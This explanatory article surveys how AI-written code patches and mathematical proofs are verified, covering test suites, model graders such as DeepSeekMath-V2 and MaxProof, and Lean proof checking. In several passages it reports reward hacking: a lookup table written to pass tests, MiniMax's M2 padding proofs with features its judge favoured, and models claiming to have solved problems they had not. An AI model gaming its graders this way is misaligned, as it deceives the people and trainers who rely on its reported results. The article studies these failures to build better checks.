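The simplest improvement is to write more tests, which language models now make easy. It is harder to write tests that catch wrong programs without rejecting unusual but correct ones. Anthropic reports that on DeepSWE, a set of 113 newly written tasks, Fable 5.1 sometimes failed because its code checked inputs more thoroughly than the reference solution did. Anthropic has an interest in explaining the failures this way, but its explanation matches what OpenAI's engineers found in the two SWE-bench sets.

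In training, tests that are too weak probably do more harm than tests that are too strict, just as lenient scorers did more harm than strict ones in the experiments with permission rules. Hiding the tests stops a model from copying their inputs into a table, but it doesn't make them more thorough. The wrong Django patches still passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, which were hidden from the start.

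A reviewer who reads the code can notice things that no test covers. The 2,900-line lookup table would be obvious to anyone who opened the file. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, combines hidden tests with further criteria. A language model judges some of these, such as whether the patch avoids certain ways of writing the code. The benchmark also fails any patch that edits files outside the task. At higher effort, Fable 5.1 met more of the correctness criteria, but its overall score fell because it made more unrequested changes, which tests alone would have missed.

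Model reviewers also miss faults. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had AI agents inspect the suspect tasks alongside human reviewers. The agents agreed with the humans about the type of fault in 74% of cases, but they identified weak tests as the problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the share that the humans found. If the reviewer's verdict is part of the reward, a model may also learn to write whatever the reviewer approves. Companies already rely on such reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Researchers have only begun to evaluate how good those reviews are.

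## DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to grade written proofs

A proof in ordinary prose can't be run like a program, and most proofs have no final answer to compare with a key. Unless the proof is in a language such as Lean, which a computer can check, someone has to read the argument and decide whether it holds. In November 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave that job to a language model. They trained a verifier to grade proofs and used its grades to reward a second model for writing them. The verifier gives a single score to the write-up, not the reasoning trace, whereas the scorers trained on PRM800K rate each step.

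### High scores for answers, low scores for proofs

The problem had become plain earlier that year. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each problem asks for a proof and is worth 7 points, so a perfect paper scores 42. Every model tried every problem four times, and two experienced olympiad contestants marked each solution. The researchers also had language models mark the solutions, with a marking scheme and a correct solution to refer to. The table gives average marks for six of the 11 models:

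| Model | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The original R1 had scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, where only the answer counts, but here it got less than 5% of the marks. Some of that gap is due to the USAMO being harder, since students qualify for it partly through AIME. But many of the mistakes were ones that an answer check never penalises. Models called crucial steps trivial, or noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held. For example, a model asked to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n might work out only the first three values, 2, 6 and 12, and correctly conclude that the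 statement is true without having proved it.

In one case, the training seems to have directly caused an error. A problem asked for all positive integers k with a certain property. Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that every even k has it, but then gave only 2 as its boxed final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that extracts a boxed answer from every response.

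The models also gave no useful warning of their errors, because they almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The researchers note only two exceptions, both attempts by o3. Other models could not be relied on to catch the errors either. As a grader, o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times the marks that people gave them. o4-mini was much closer to the human graders overall, but it gave solutions from OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than they did.

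These scores are now out of date. In July 2025, four months after the USAMO, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is harder. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, where a jury of models marked the solutions and people then reviewed all of them. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote was the first to get full marks at the IMO, in 2026. DeepSeekMath-V2 is still worth studying because DeepSeek published how it moved from training on final answers to training on proofs.

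### Training the verifier

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. One of its existing models wrote proofs and revised them several times, and mathematicians scored a sample on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap.

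One could prove that n² + n is always even by writing it as n(n + 1) and pointing out that one of any two consecutive integers is even. That proof would earn a score of 1, while the three worked cases would earn 0.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, and writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score. If s is the experts' score and s′ the verifier's, its reward is

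R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 therefore earns half the reward.

This is an outcome reward for grading, so it can reward a correct score that was given for a wrong reason. Suppose the verifier gives the three worked cases a score of 0 because "3² + 3 is 13, which is odd". The score is right and earns the full reward, but the fault is invented, and a proof writer who tried to fix it would waste effort.

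DeepSeek's remedy was a second verifier, which it calls a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the first verifier's analysis, and judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of analyses on the same three levels to train it. DeepSeek then went back to the first verifier and multiplied its reward by the quality score from the second:

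R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

Because the reward terms are multiplied, a correct score with an invented reason now gets no reward. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The evidence for this improvement is partly circular, since the meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and the measurement. But checking whether a particular fault is real is easier than searching a whole proof for faults, which is some reason to trust the meta-verifier more than the verifier.

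*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies the same division of labour to existing verifiers. Its method cuts a proof into pieces, has the verifier look for errors in each piece, and sends every alleged error to a separate model for confirmation. Smaller pieces improved results at first, but the gains then levelled off.

### Rewarding the writer for admitting faults

DeepSeek had noticed the behaviour that Petrov and colleagues described. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore did not base the writer's reward on the verifier's score alone.

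So the writer has to produce a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, in the same format that the verifier uses. Its reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self).

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is the closeness of the writer's own score to the verifier's, multiplied by the quality of the reasons it gives. If those reasons always get full marks, the rewards work out as follows:

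| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that rates its own worthless proof as correct loses 0.24 in reward. Rating that proof accurately still earns far less than writing a valid one, so the model does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it submits the proof.

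This reward encourages a fairly coarse kind of honesty. If a writer assigns probability p to its proof being valid and 1 − p to its being worthless, claiming a score of 1 earns an average of 0.24p for the self-assessment, and claiming 0 earns 0.24(1 − p). Claiming 1 is the better choice whenever p is above one half, so a writer that assigns 55% and one that assigns 95% will report the same score. "Valid" here means accepted by the verifier, so a writer that has learned which errors the verifier misses gets the full reward for calling proofs with those errors perfect.

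The self-assessment term may not be essential. When NVIDIA adapted DeepSeek's method for the 2026 IMO, it removed the term and used separate runs of its models for the checking.

### Labels from extra computation

As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. Paying mathematicians to label them gets slower with every round. DeepSeek replaced them with repeated checking:

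1. The verifier reads each new proof many times and writes a separate analysis each time.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the model checks that report several times. The report stands if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reading turns up a confirmed fault, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

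If a single reading has a 20% chance of catching a subtle error, the chance that 16 independent readings all miss it is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. The verifier can then train on the label these readings produce and learn to catch the error more often in one reading. DeepSeek used this procedure for all the new labels in the last two rounds of training and says that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments when it checked them.

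The arithmetic depends on the readings being independent. If the verifier can never detect some kind of error, more readings won't help. The procedure would label a proof with that error 1, and the next verifier would be trained to accept it.

### What the method achieved

For hard problems, DeepSeek adds a search. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each round, it takes the 64 best proofs and pairs each with eight analyses from its checks, preferably ones that report faults. It writes a corrected proof for every pair, which gives 512 new proofs. The search stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks.

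With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, for 83.3% of the marks. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these figures don't depend on the verifier, but they are not official competition results, and the problems had been public for some months. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof, which the models of early 2025 hardly ever did.

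Other groups have had similar success with this method. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's model, using nearly the same search, scored 116 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam and 41 out of 42 on the 2026 USAMO. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026) then entered a further-trained version in the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal threshold. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

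### Why false acceptances matter most

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a valid proof or accept an invalid one, and the second mistake does much more damage when valid proofs are rare. Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, t the share of valid proofs that the verifier accepts, and f the share of invalid proofs that it accepts. Then

share of accepted proofs that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f).

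Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs of hard theorems and 100 of them are valid:

| Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Number accepted, valid and invalid | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90 and 90 | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | 100 and 90 | 47% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 and 9 | 9% |
| 45% | 1% | 45 and 9 | 17% |

The verifier in the first row gives the right verdict 90% of the time, but half of the proofs it accepts are wrong. Accepting every valid proof would hardly lower that share. The verifier in the last row rejects more than half of the valid proofs, but the proofs it accepts are far more likely to be valid than those the first verifier accepts.

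Training can make this worse. Suppose the 90 invalid proofs that the verifier accepted in the first row all have the same fault, which it never detects. A proof with that fault is rewarded every time, while a valid proof is rewarded only 90% of the time. As with a shortcut that reliably gives the right answer, training will favour the fault over valid reasoning, and the 10% error rate measured at the start will no longer apply.

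NVIDIA's team measured how much it costs to keep false acceptances low. They had three versions of their model judge 300 proofs, most of them difficult cases, and compared several rules for accepting a proof:

| Rule | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, all 8 readings favourable | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Two specialised models, all 16 favourable | 1.1% | 81.3% |
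| Same two, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Same two, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

They chose the unanimous rule even though it rejects four out of five valid proofs. A valid proof that the rule rejects stays in the pool and can be used to write a better version, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof. If only a tenth of the proofs were valid and these rates still held, 35% of the proofs accepted by the unanimous rule would be wrong, compared with 79% for the 14-of-16 rule. The rates would probably be lower for ordinary proofs, which contain cruder mistakes.

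One of the 25 unanimously accepted proofs deserved no marks, because it assumed that rearranging the columns of a grid would not change the problem. An explicit counterexample shows that its answer is wrong. All three versions of the model had read the proof eight times each, and they gave it full marks all 24 times.

The table may also understate the problem, because Moshkov and colleagues treated the verdicts of a jury of three other companies' models as correct. At the IMO, that jury and NVIDIA's own verifier both scored the system at about 32, two points above the official result, and both gave too much credit on the same two problems. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. Adding judges from other companies therefore doesn't fully solve the problem either.

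### How MaxProof limits false acceptances

The Chinese company MiniMax ran into this problem during training. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes the company's system for its M3 model, and a MiniMax blog post of the same name explains what went wrong with the previous model, M2.

MiniMax trained M2 to write proofs using scores from a single judge with a marking scheme. The scores kept rising, but the share of proofs that scored high with this judge and low with an independent grader grew from 2.9% to 8.0%. M2 had learned what a good solution looks like to that judge. Its proofs nearly tripled in length, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and between 70% and 80% of them now had numbered step headings and a section called "Verification". The share opening with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. At the hardest points, M2 would write that something "can be shown" and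 move on.

MiniMax concluded that a verifier used for training should above all avoid false acceptances, even if it rejects more valid proofs as a result. M3's verifier has four layers:

1. Simple rules give 0 to abnormal responses, such as very long ones, before any model reads them.
2. A language model rewrites the remaining proofs in a uniform format, so that headings and stock phrases can't earn marks.
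3. Three judges score each proof. Between them they use two different models, and some have a marking scheme while others must find the errors unaided.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

If each judge accepted 90% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones, and their mistakes were independent, all three would accept 73% of the valid proofs and only 0.1% of the invalid ones. In a batch where 10% of the proofs are valid, about 1% of those accepted by all three would be wrong, compared with half of those accepted by a single judge. If all three judges made the same mistakes, half would still be wrong. The real benefit is somewhere in between and depends on how different the judges are, which is presumably why MiniMax varies both the models and their instructions.

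MiniMax also discards any group of proofs whose scores are nearly equal, because GRPO-style training would otherwise treat small random differences between them as real ones.

These judges were other companies' leading models. MiniMax then used their verdicts to train M3 to find errors for itself, with the reward

R = 0.7 × R_error + 0.3 × R_verdict.

R_error measures whether M3 describes the same errors as the judges, and R_verdict measures whether it reaches the same overall verdict. Comparing M3's output with the judges' serves the same purpose as DeepSeek's meta-verifier, but a matching verdict with invented reasons still scores 0.3 here and would score zero under DeepSeek's method. M3 also learned to repair flawed proofs, using the failed attempts and the judges' criticisms from the earlier training.

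When M3 takes a test, it writes 32 proofs and checks each one four times. In each of up to ten rounds, it picks four promising proofs and writes a local repair and a fresh attempt for each. It stops early only if at least two proofs pass every check, because one of them might have been wrongly accepted. M3 then compares the finalists two at a time in a knockout tournament. MiniMax says one of the most useful details was an instruction to separate what a proof states from what the verifier has worked out. Without it, the verifier tends to complete an unfinished proof and then give it full marks.

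M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, the same as DeepSeekMath-V2, and 36 on the 2026 USAMO. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* reports that two judge models graded the USAMO proofs and the lower mark counted. NVIDIA's model scored five points more on the USAMO with a search much like DeepSeek's, so the strict verifier has not produced the best results. But the underlying models differ too much for these scores to settle which method is better. MiniMax has stronger evidence in the failure of M2, which relied on a single lenient judge. The search also has a weakness, because M3 checks its own proofs and no longer has another company's model as a second check.

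### How well models grade proofs now

Three studies from 2026 compare model graders with human experts, and they suggest that false acceptances are still common.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. Seven models then marked the same proofs. The best, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

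A grader's overall pass rate can hide these mistakes. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest of any model's to the experts', but it passed 39.6% of the bad proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones. These errors largely offset each other in the overall rate.

How much the 38% matters depends on what share of the graded proofs are good. In this collection two-thirds were good, so only about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed was bad. If a tenth had been good, as in the earlier calculation, nearly four in five of the proofs it passed would have been bad.

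The graders were most lenient in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new and a grader can mistake a confident description of the construction for the construction itself. In complex analysis, several models were harsher than the experts, who accepted proofs that left standard steps unstated. Two of the weaker graders also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

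The results look better in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), which used olympiad proofs. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The six models scored from 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) to 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs, and were also more likely to change their verdict when asked again.

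Naik and colleagues found two common ways that flawed proofs get past the verifier. In the first, the verifier repeats the faulty reasoning word for word and approves it. For instance, one proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the verifier repeated the combination without flagging the error. In the second, the verifier identifies a missing justification, makes one up and credits the proof with it. MiniMax's instruction was meant to prevent this second failure.

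One of the researchers' prompts uses this habit by having the model repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. No single prompt found all 140 known errors. The strictest found 108, and a set of 12 prompts together found nearly all of them. For everyday grading, the researchers had the model read each proof 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepted the proof if at least eight readings were favourable. On one of the three test sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the much larger models.

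Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a flawed proof and rejecting a valid one, but the two mistakes are not equally bad in training. A strict prompt asking for a step-by-step check cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it led the model to reject so many valid proofs. The same prompt brought false acceptances close to zero for most models. Naik and colleagues reasonably suspected that the models were rejecting most proofs without finding the real errors. Even so, a company choosing a verifier for training might prefer that prompt to the one with the best balanced accuracy.

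### What a marking scheme adds

Human olympiad graders work from a marking scheme, and it seems natural to give one to a model. The most direct test is *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026). They took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and planted errors by hand, such as using a lemma without justification, each meant to lower the mark by a certain number of points. Models then marked the 48 resulting solutions out of 7, either with a reference solution and marking scheme or with neither.

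The study measures agreement with the experts using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model scored above 0.53 without the extra material, and none reached 0.70 with it. When each model took its most frequent mark from 16 attempts, the extra material raised the score by 0.06 on average. Some small models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference solution and made up claims about it.

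These figures probably make the models look worse than they would as verifiers in training, because assigning partial credit is harder than deciding whether a proof is valid, and 48 solutions to six problems is a small test. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* warns against drawing conclusions about graders from a single benchmark. Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme, which penalised advanced theorems used without proof, but the correlation between its marks and the experts' barely changed, going from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that detailed instructions can't do much to improve a grader. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because the experts had marked by the more lenient scheme and the model was given a scheme both times.

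How the model uses the scheme may matter more. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then judge how fair each argument was. The model returned most often to the marks that seemed most promising or that it had examined least. With the same reference material, this method raised Qwen3.5-27B's agreement with the experts from 0.30 to 0.57, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 0.64 to 0.66.

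All of this requires a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier doesn't need one, but the graders in this study agreed least with the experts when they had no reference solution.

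## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: proofs checked by computer

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

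The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, notes that the three withdrawn papers had no such code. This alone is weak evidence for Lean, because the same error led to all three withdrawals, and a faulty paper picked at random would have lacked Lean code 55% of the time anyway. The way Lean checks a proof is a better reason to think it would have caught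 the error.

### How Lean checks a proof

The previous section's example, that n² + n is even for every whole number n, takes four lines:

```
theorem even_example (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have h : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The first line names and states the theorem. Lean now has a goal, the statement still to be proved. The second line factorises n² + n with "ring", a tool that proves algebraic identities. The third line substitutes the factorised form into the goal, and the last uses a theorem from Lean's library that the product of a number and its successor is even. No goal remains, so the proof is complete.

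If the second line had n − 1 in place of n + 1, "ring" would fail and Lean would report an error there. The three worked cases that the models of early 2025 were prone to rely on would also fail, because the goal covers every n. The egg trace would fail too. Its conclusion, 15 × 12 − 20 = 160, is true, but Lean would reject the line claiming that 15 × 12 = 170.

Tools like "ring" turn each line into a much longer proof in elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks those steps. A mistake in a tool therefore normally produces an error message rather than a false theorem. The kernel can also have faults, and Xena mentions one that came to light in 2026.

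Lean's library, Mathlib, keeps such proofs short. It holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as the main reason for choosing Lean over other proof assistants.

### From 20 work-years to 11 days

Until recently people had to write formal proofs by hand. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. Hales dates the change to 2026, when AI systems began to formalise whole papers and textbooks. In September Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its system had produced in 11 days. The proof is about five times the size of Mathlib, though a longer proof is not necessarily a greater achievement.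 The company Math Inc. formalised a theorem on sphere packing in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, and later pruning cut that to about 200,000.

Checking on that scale takes such powerful hardware that most readers would have to trust someone else's run. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who runs the Xena blog to look at the Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

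These projects started from proofs that mathematicians already had. Most of the problems in lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* also have known proofs. The leaderboard collects hard theorems that are mostly easy to state with Mathlib's existing definitions, and Axiom Math's Axiom Prover leads it with 264 problems solved. OpenAI's model also had to find its arguments, so the leaderboard is only a partial guide to how well a system would do on open problems.

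### A reward that needs every step to hold

Lean's verdict can also serve as a training reward:

R = 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof of the given statement, and 0 otherwise.

This is an outcome reward, because the model gets one number for the finished proof. But Lean accepts a proof only if it accepts every step, so for a proof of n steps one could equally write

R = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ,

where each v is 1 if that step is valid and 0 if it isn't. OpenAI's process reward model multiplied step scores in the same way, but its factors were a model's estimates, so long solutions lost marks even when every step was valid. A valid Lean proof earns 1 at any length.

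Checking proofs in Lean largely avoids rewarding flawed reasoning. In the earlier hypothetical batch, more than half of the rewarded responses were lucky answers, which would have earned no reward as Lean proofs.

Checking proofs by computer differs most from using a model grader when most attempts fail. Suppose OpenAI's model had produced one confident but invalid proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems on which it made no progress. A grader that accepted 1% of invalid proofs would have passed 36 of them, about one for every ten real results.

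Lean's reward is still a coarse training signal, since a proof with a single gap earns 0, the same as gibberish. Lean reports which line failed and what remained to be proved, so a developer could give credit for the valid lines. But a model could then earn credit by padding its proofs with true but useless lines. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) introduces Lean with a theorem that 2 = 2, a line that Lean would accept in any proof.

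### The unchecked trace

These checks apply only to the write-up. Lean is not given the reasoning trace in which the model found the proof. If the proof passes, training makes every token of that trace more probable too, including any false starts.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning traces behind the 722 manuscripts either. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries reasoning traces, because they are compressed accounts of the attempts.

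The reasoning trace hardly matters to anyone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. The theorem would be just as true if the trace were nonsense, or if the model had worked without writing out its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes does. But mathematicians usually also want to know things that a Lean proof doesn't contain, such as where the key idea came from and which natural approaches fail.

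Lean checks only the code, not the accompanying paper, so the paper can contain a faulty step that the code does not use. The theorem would still be proved, but a reader trying to learn the argument from the paper would get stuck at that step.

### What a person still has to confirm

A Lean proof establishes exactly the statement at its top, which may not be the statement in the paper. Xena's example is a faulty attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version covers all a, b and c in ℕ, Lean's symbol for the natural numbers. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it is false, because ℕ includes 0 in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A model asked to prove it would fail, but a model asked to prove or disprove it could give a valid counterexample that does not apply to the real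 theorem. This kind of slip deserves attention because 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, by Leech and colleagues' count.

A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. Lean's official website defines a prime as a number greater than 1 with no divisor strictly between 1 and itself, then proves that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor. If someone left "greater than 1" out of the definition, 1 would count as prime. Since 1 divides everything, the theorem would then have a one-line proof, and Lean would accept it.

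Such mistakes are harder to rule out when more of the statement rests on new definitions. One of OpenAI's papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so a mathematician who knows Lean can check the statement quickly without reading the 199 pages.

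Axiom's announced formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. The definitions its statement depends on are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. According to Xena, nobody is known to have claimed to have checked them carefully, and the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definitions left one of the groups off that list, the theorem would be false and unprovable, so the proof is good evidence against mistakes of that kind. But if a definition mistakenly let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would only be easier to prove.

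Xena found a simpler mismatch in OpenAI's release. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so the presence of Lean code does not show that a paper's main theorem was checked. For many of the other papers, Xena says, nobody had yet systematically compared the theorem in the code with the one in the paper, though it saw no reason to expect failures.

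Some checks don't require a mathematician. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that closes any goal without proof, and a programmer can also add new axioms, which Lean accepts as true. A tool called Comparator guards against both. It confirms that the submitted proof uses only permitted axioms, typically three standard ones, and that it proves a statement someone else wrote in advance. It can also run the proof through a second, independently written checker.

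Comparator works less well on questions that require an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the challenge is to define a number called "answer" and prove that it equals 15 × 12 − 20. A model could define "answer" as 15 × 12 − 20, which would make the proof trivial. According to the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, every such definition therefore needs a further check, possibly by a person. An answer key would be enough for the egg problem, because it would show that the expected answer is the number 160, but open problems have no answer key.

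### VeriLogic: Lean for everyday logic

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, tried to bring this kind of checking to reasoning in ordinary language. Their problems give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one example:

- Elian is sophisticated and appreciates culture.
- Anyone who appreciates culture travels extensively, and anyone who travels extensively becomes experienced.
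- If Elian is experienced, he cannot both lack refinement and be sophisticated.
- He either lacks refinement or has good taste.
- He cannot have both good and bad taste.

The facts imply that he is experienced, so he doesn't lack refinement. He therefore has good taste, and the statement that he has bad taste is false.

A language model first translates the facts and rules into Lean axioms and the question into a formal statement P. The model in training then writes three arguments, one for P, one for "not P", and one that neither follows from the facts. In the first two, it also tries to prove the statement in Lean. Finally, it chooses an answer.

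Ordinary GRPO would give the whole response one advantage. VeriLogic adds a separate one for each line of reasoning and applies it only to the tokens in that part:

A_token = A_response + λ × A_part.

A_response depends on the final answer and the format. A_part depends on whether that part's verdict is right, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether the verdict agrees with the proof and the final answer. If the model correctly concludes that P is true but its proof fails, the part arguing for P earns credit for the verdict but not for the proof or consistency.

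The full system raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B on six sets of problems from 76.7% to 90.4%, compared with 81.0% for ordinary GRPO. For Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues also measured what each component contributed:

| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problem in ordinary language, no training | 80.7% |
| Problem with its Lean translation, no training | 90.0% |
| Translation, GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
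| Translation, GRPO with rewards for answer and format | 92.7% |
| Translation, GRPO with added rewards for each part | 93.7% |
| The same, with up to three repairs of failed proofs | 96.5% |

Just giving the model the translated problem accounts for more than half of the improvement. Random rewards produced most of the gain that ordinary GRPO did, as they had with an earlier Qwen model in the experiments on spurious rewards. The paper's main idea, rewarding separate parts, added about one percentage point, or some 16 of the 1,700 test questions, which could be chance.

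There is better evidence that such rewards have to be applied to the right part of the text. When the researchers spread each part's reward over the whole response, accuracy fell to 90.8%, below that of ordinary GRPO. When they swapped the rewards for the parts arguing for and against P, it fell to 72.8%.

Lean checks the formal proofs in this reasoning, but not the sentences around them. It also can't confirm that an answer is unknown, because a model that proves neither P nor "not P" may simply be too weak at proofs. For those problems, the reward still depends on the answer key.

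### Why translation is the weak point

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an accepted proof doesn't show that the axioms mean the same as the original sentences. In their translation of the Elian problem, for example, "Either lacks refinement or has good taste" becomes Lean's "or", which allows both to be true. The answer to that problem is the same under the other reading. But suppose we knew only this sentence and that Elian has good taste, and the question was whether he lacks refinement. The answer would be false if "either … or" rules out both, and unknown if it allows both. Lean would accept a correct proof under either reading, so its check can't establish which one the writer meant.

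A bad translation can also make the axioms contradict one another, and Lean can then prove any statement, including both P and "not P".

Lean's error messages help a model write a translation that compiles. Over several rounds of repair, the share of VeriLogic's translations that passed Lean's checks rose from 58.0% to 99.6%, while the share of problems with a successful proof rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. But passing shows only that a translation is well-formed Lean, so the misstated Fermat theorem would pass too. A model that keeps editing until the errors stop may even move the translation further from the original sentence's meaning, because the error messages don't indicate whether the two match.

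The test problems also leave out the hardest cases. Chen and colleagues kept a problem only if its translation compiled, and kept a true-or-false problem only if Lean had also accepted a proof of the expected answer. This filtering is sensible for training because it removes many bad translations. But it means the 96.5% applies to problems whose translations had already passed these checks, and users' questions aren't filtered this way.

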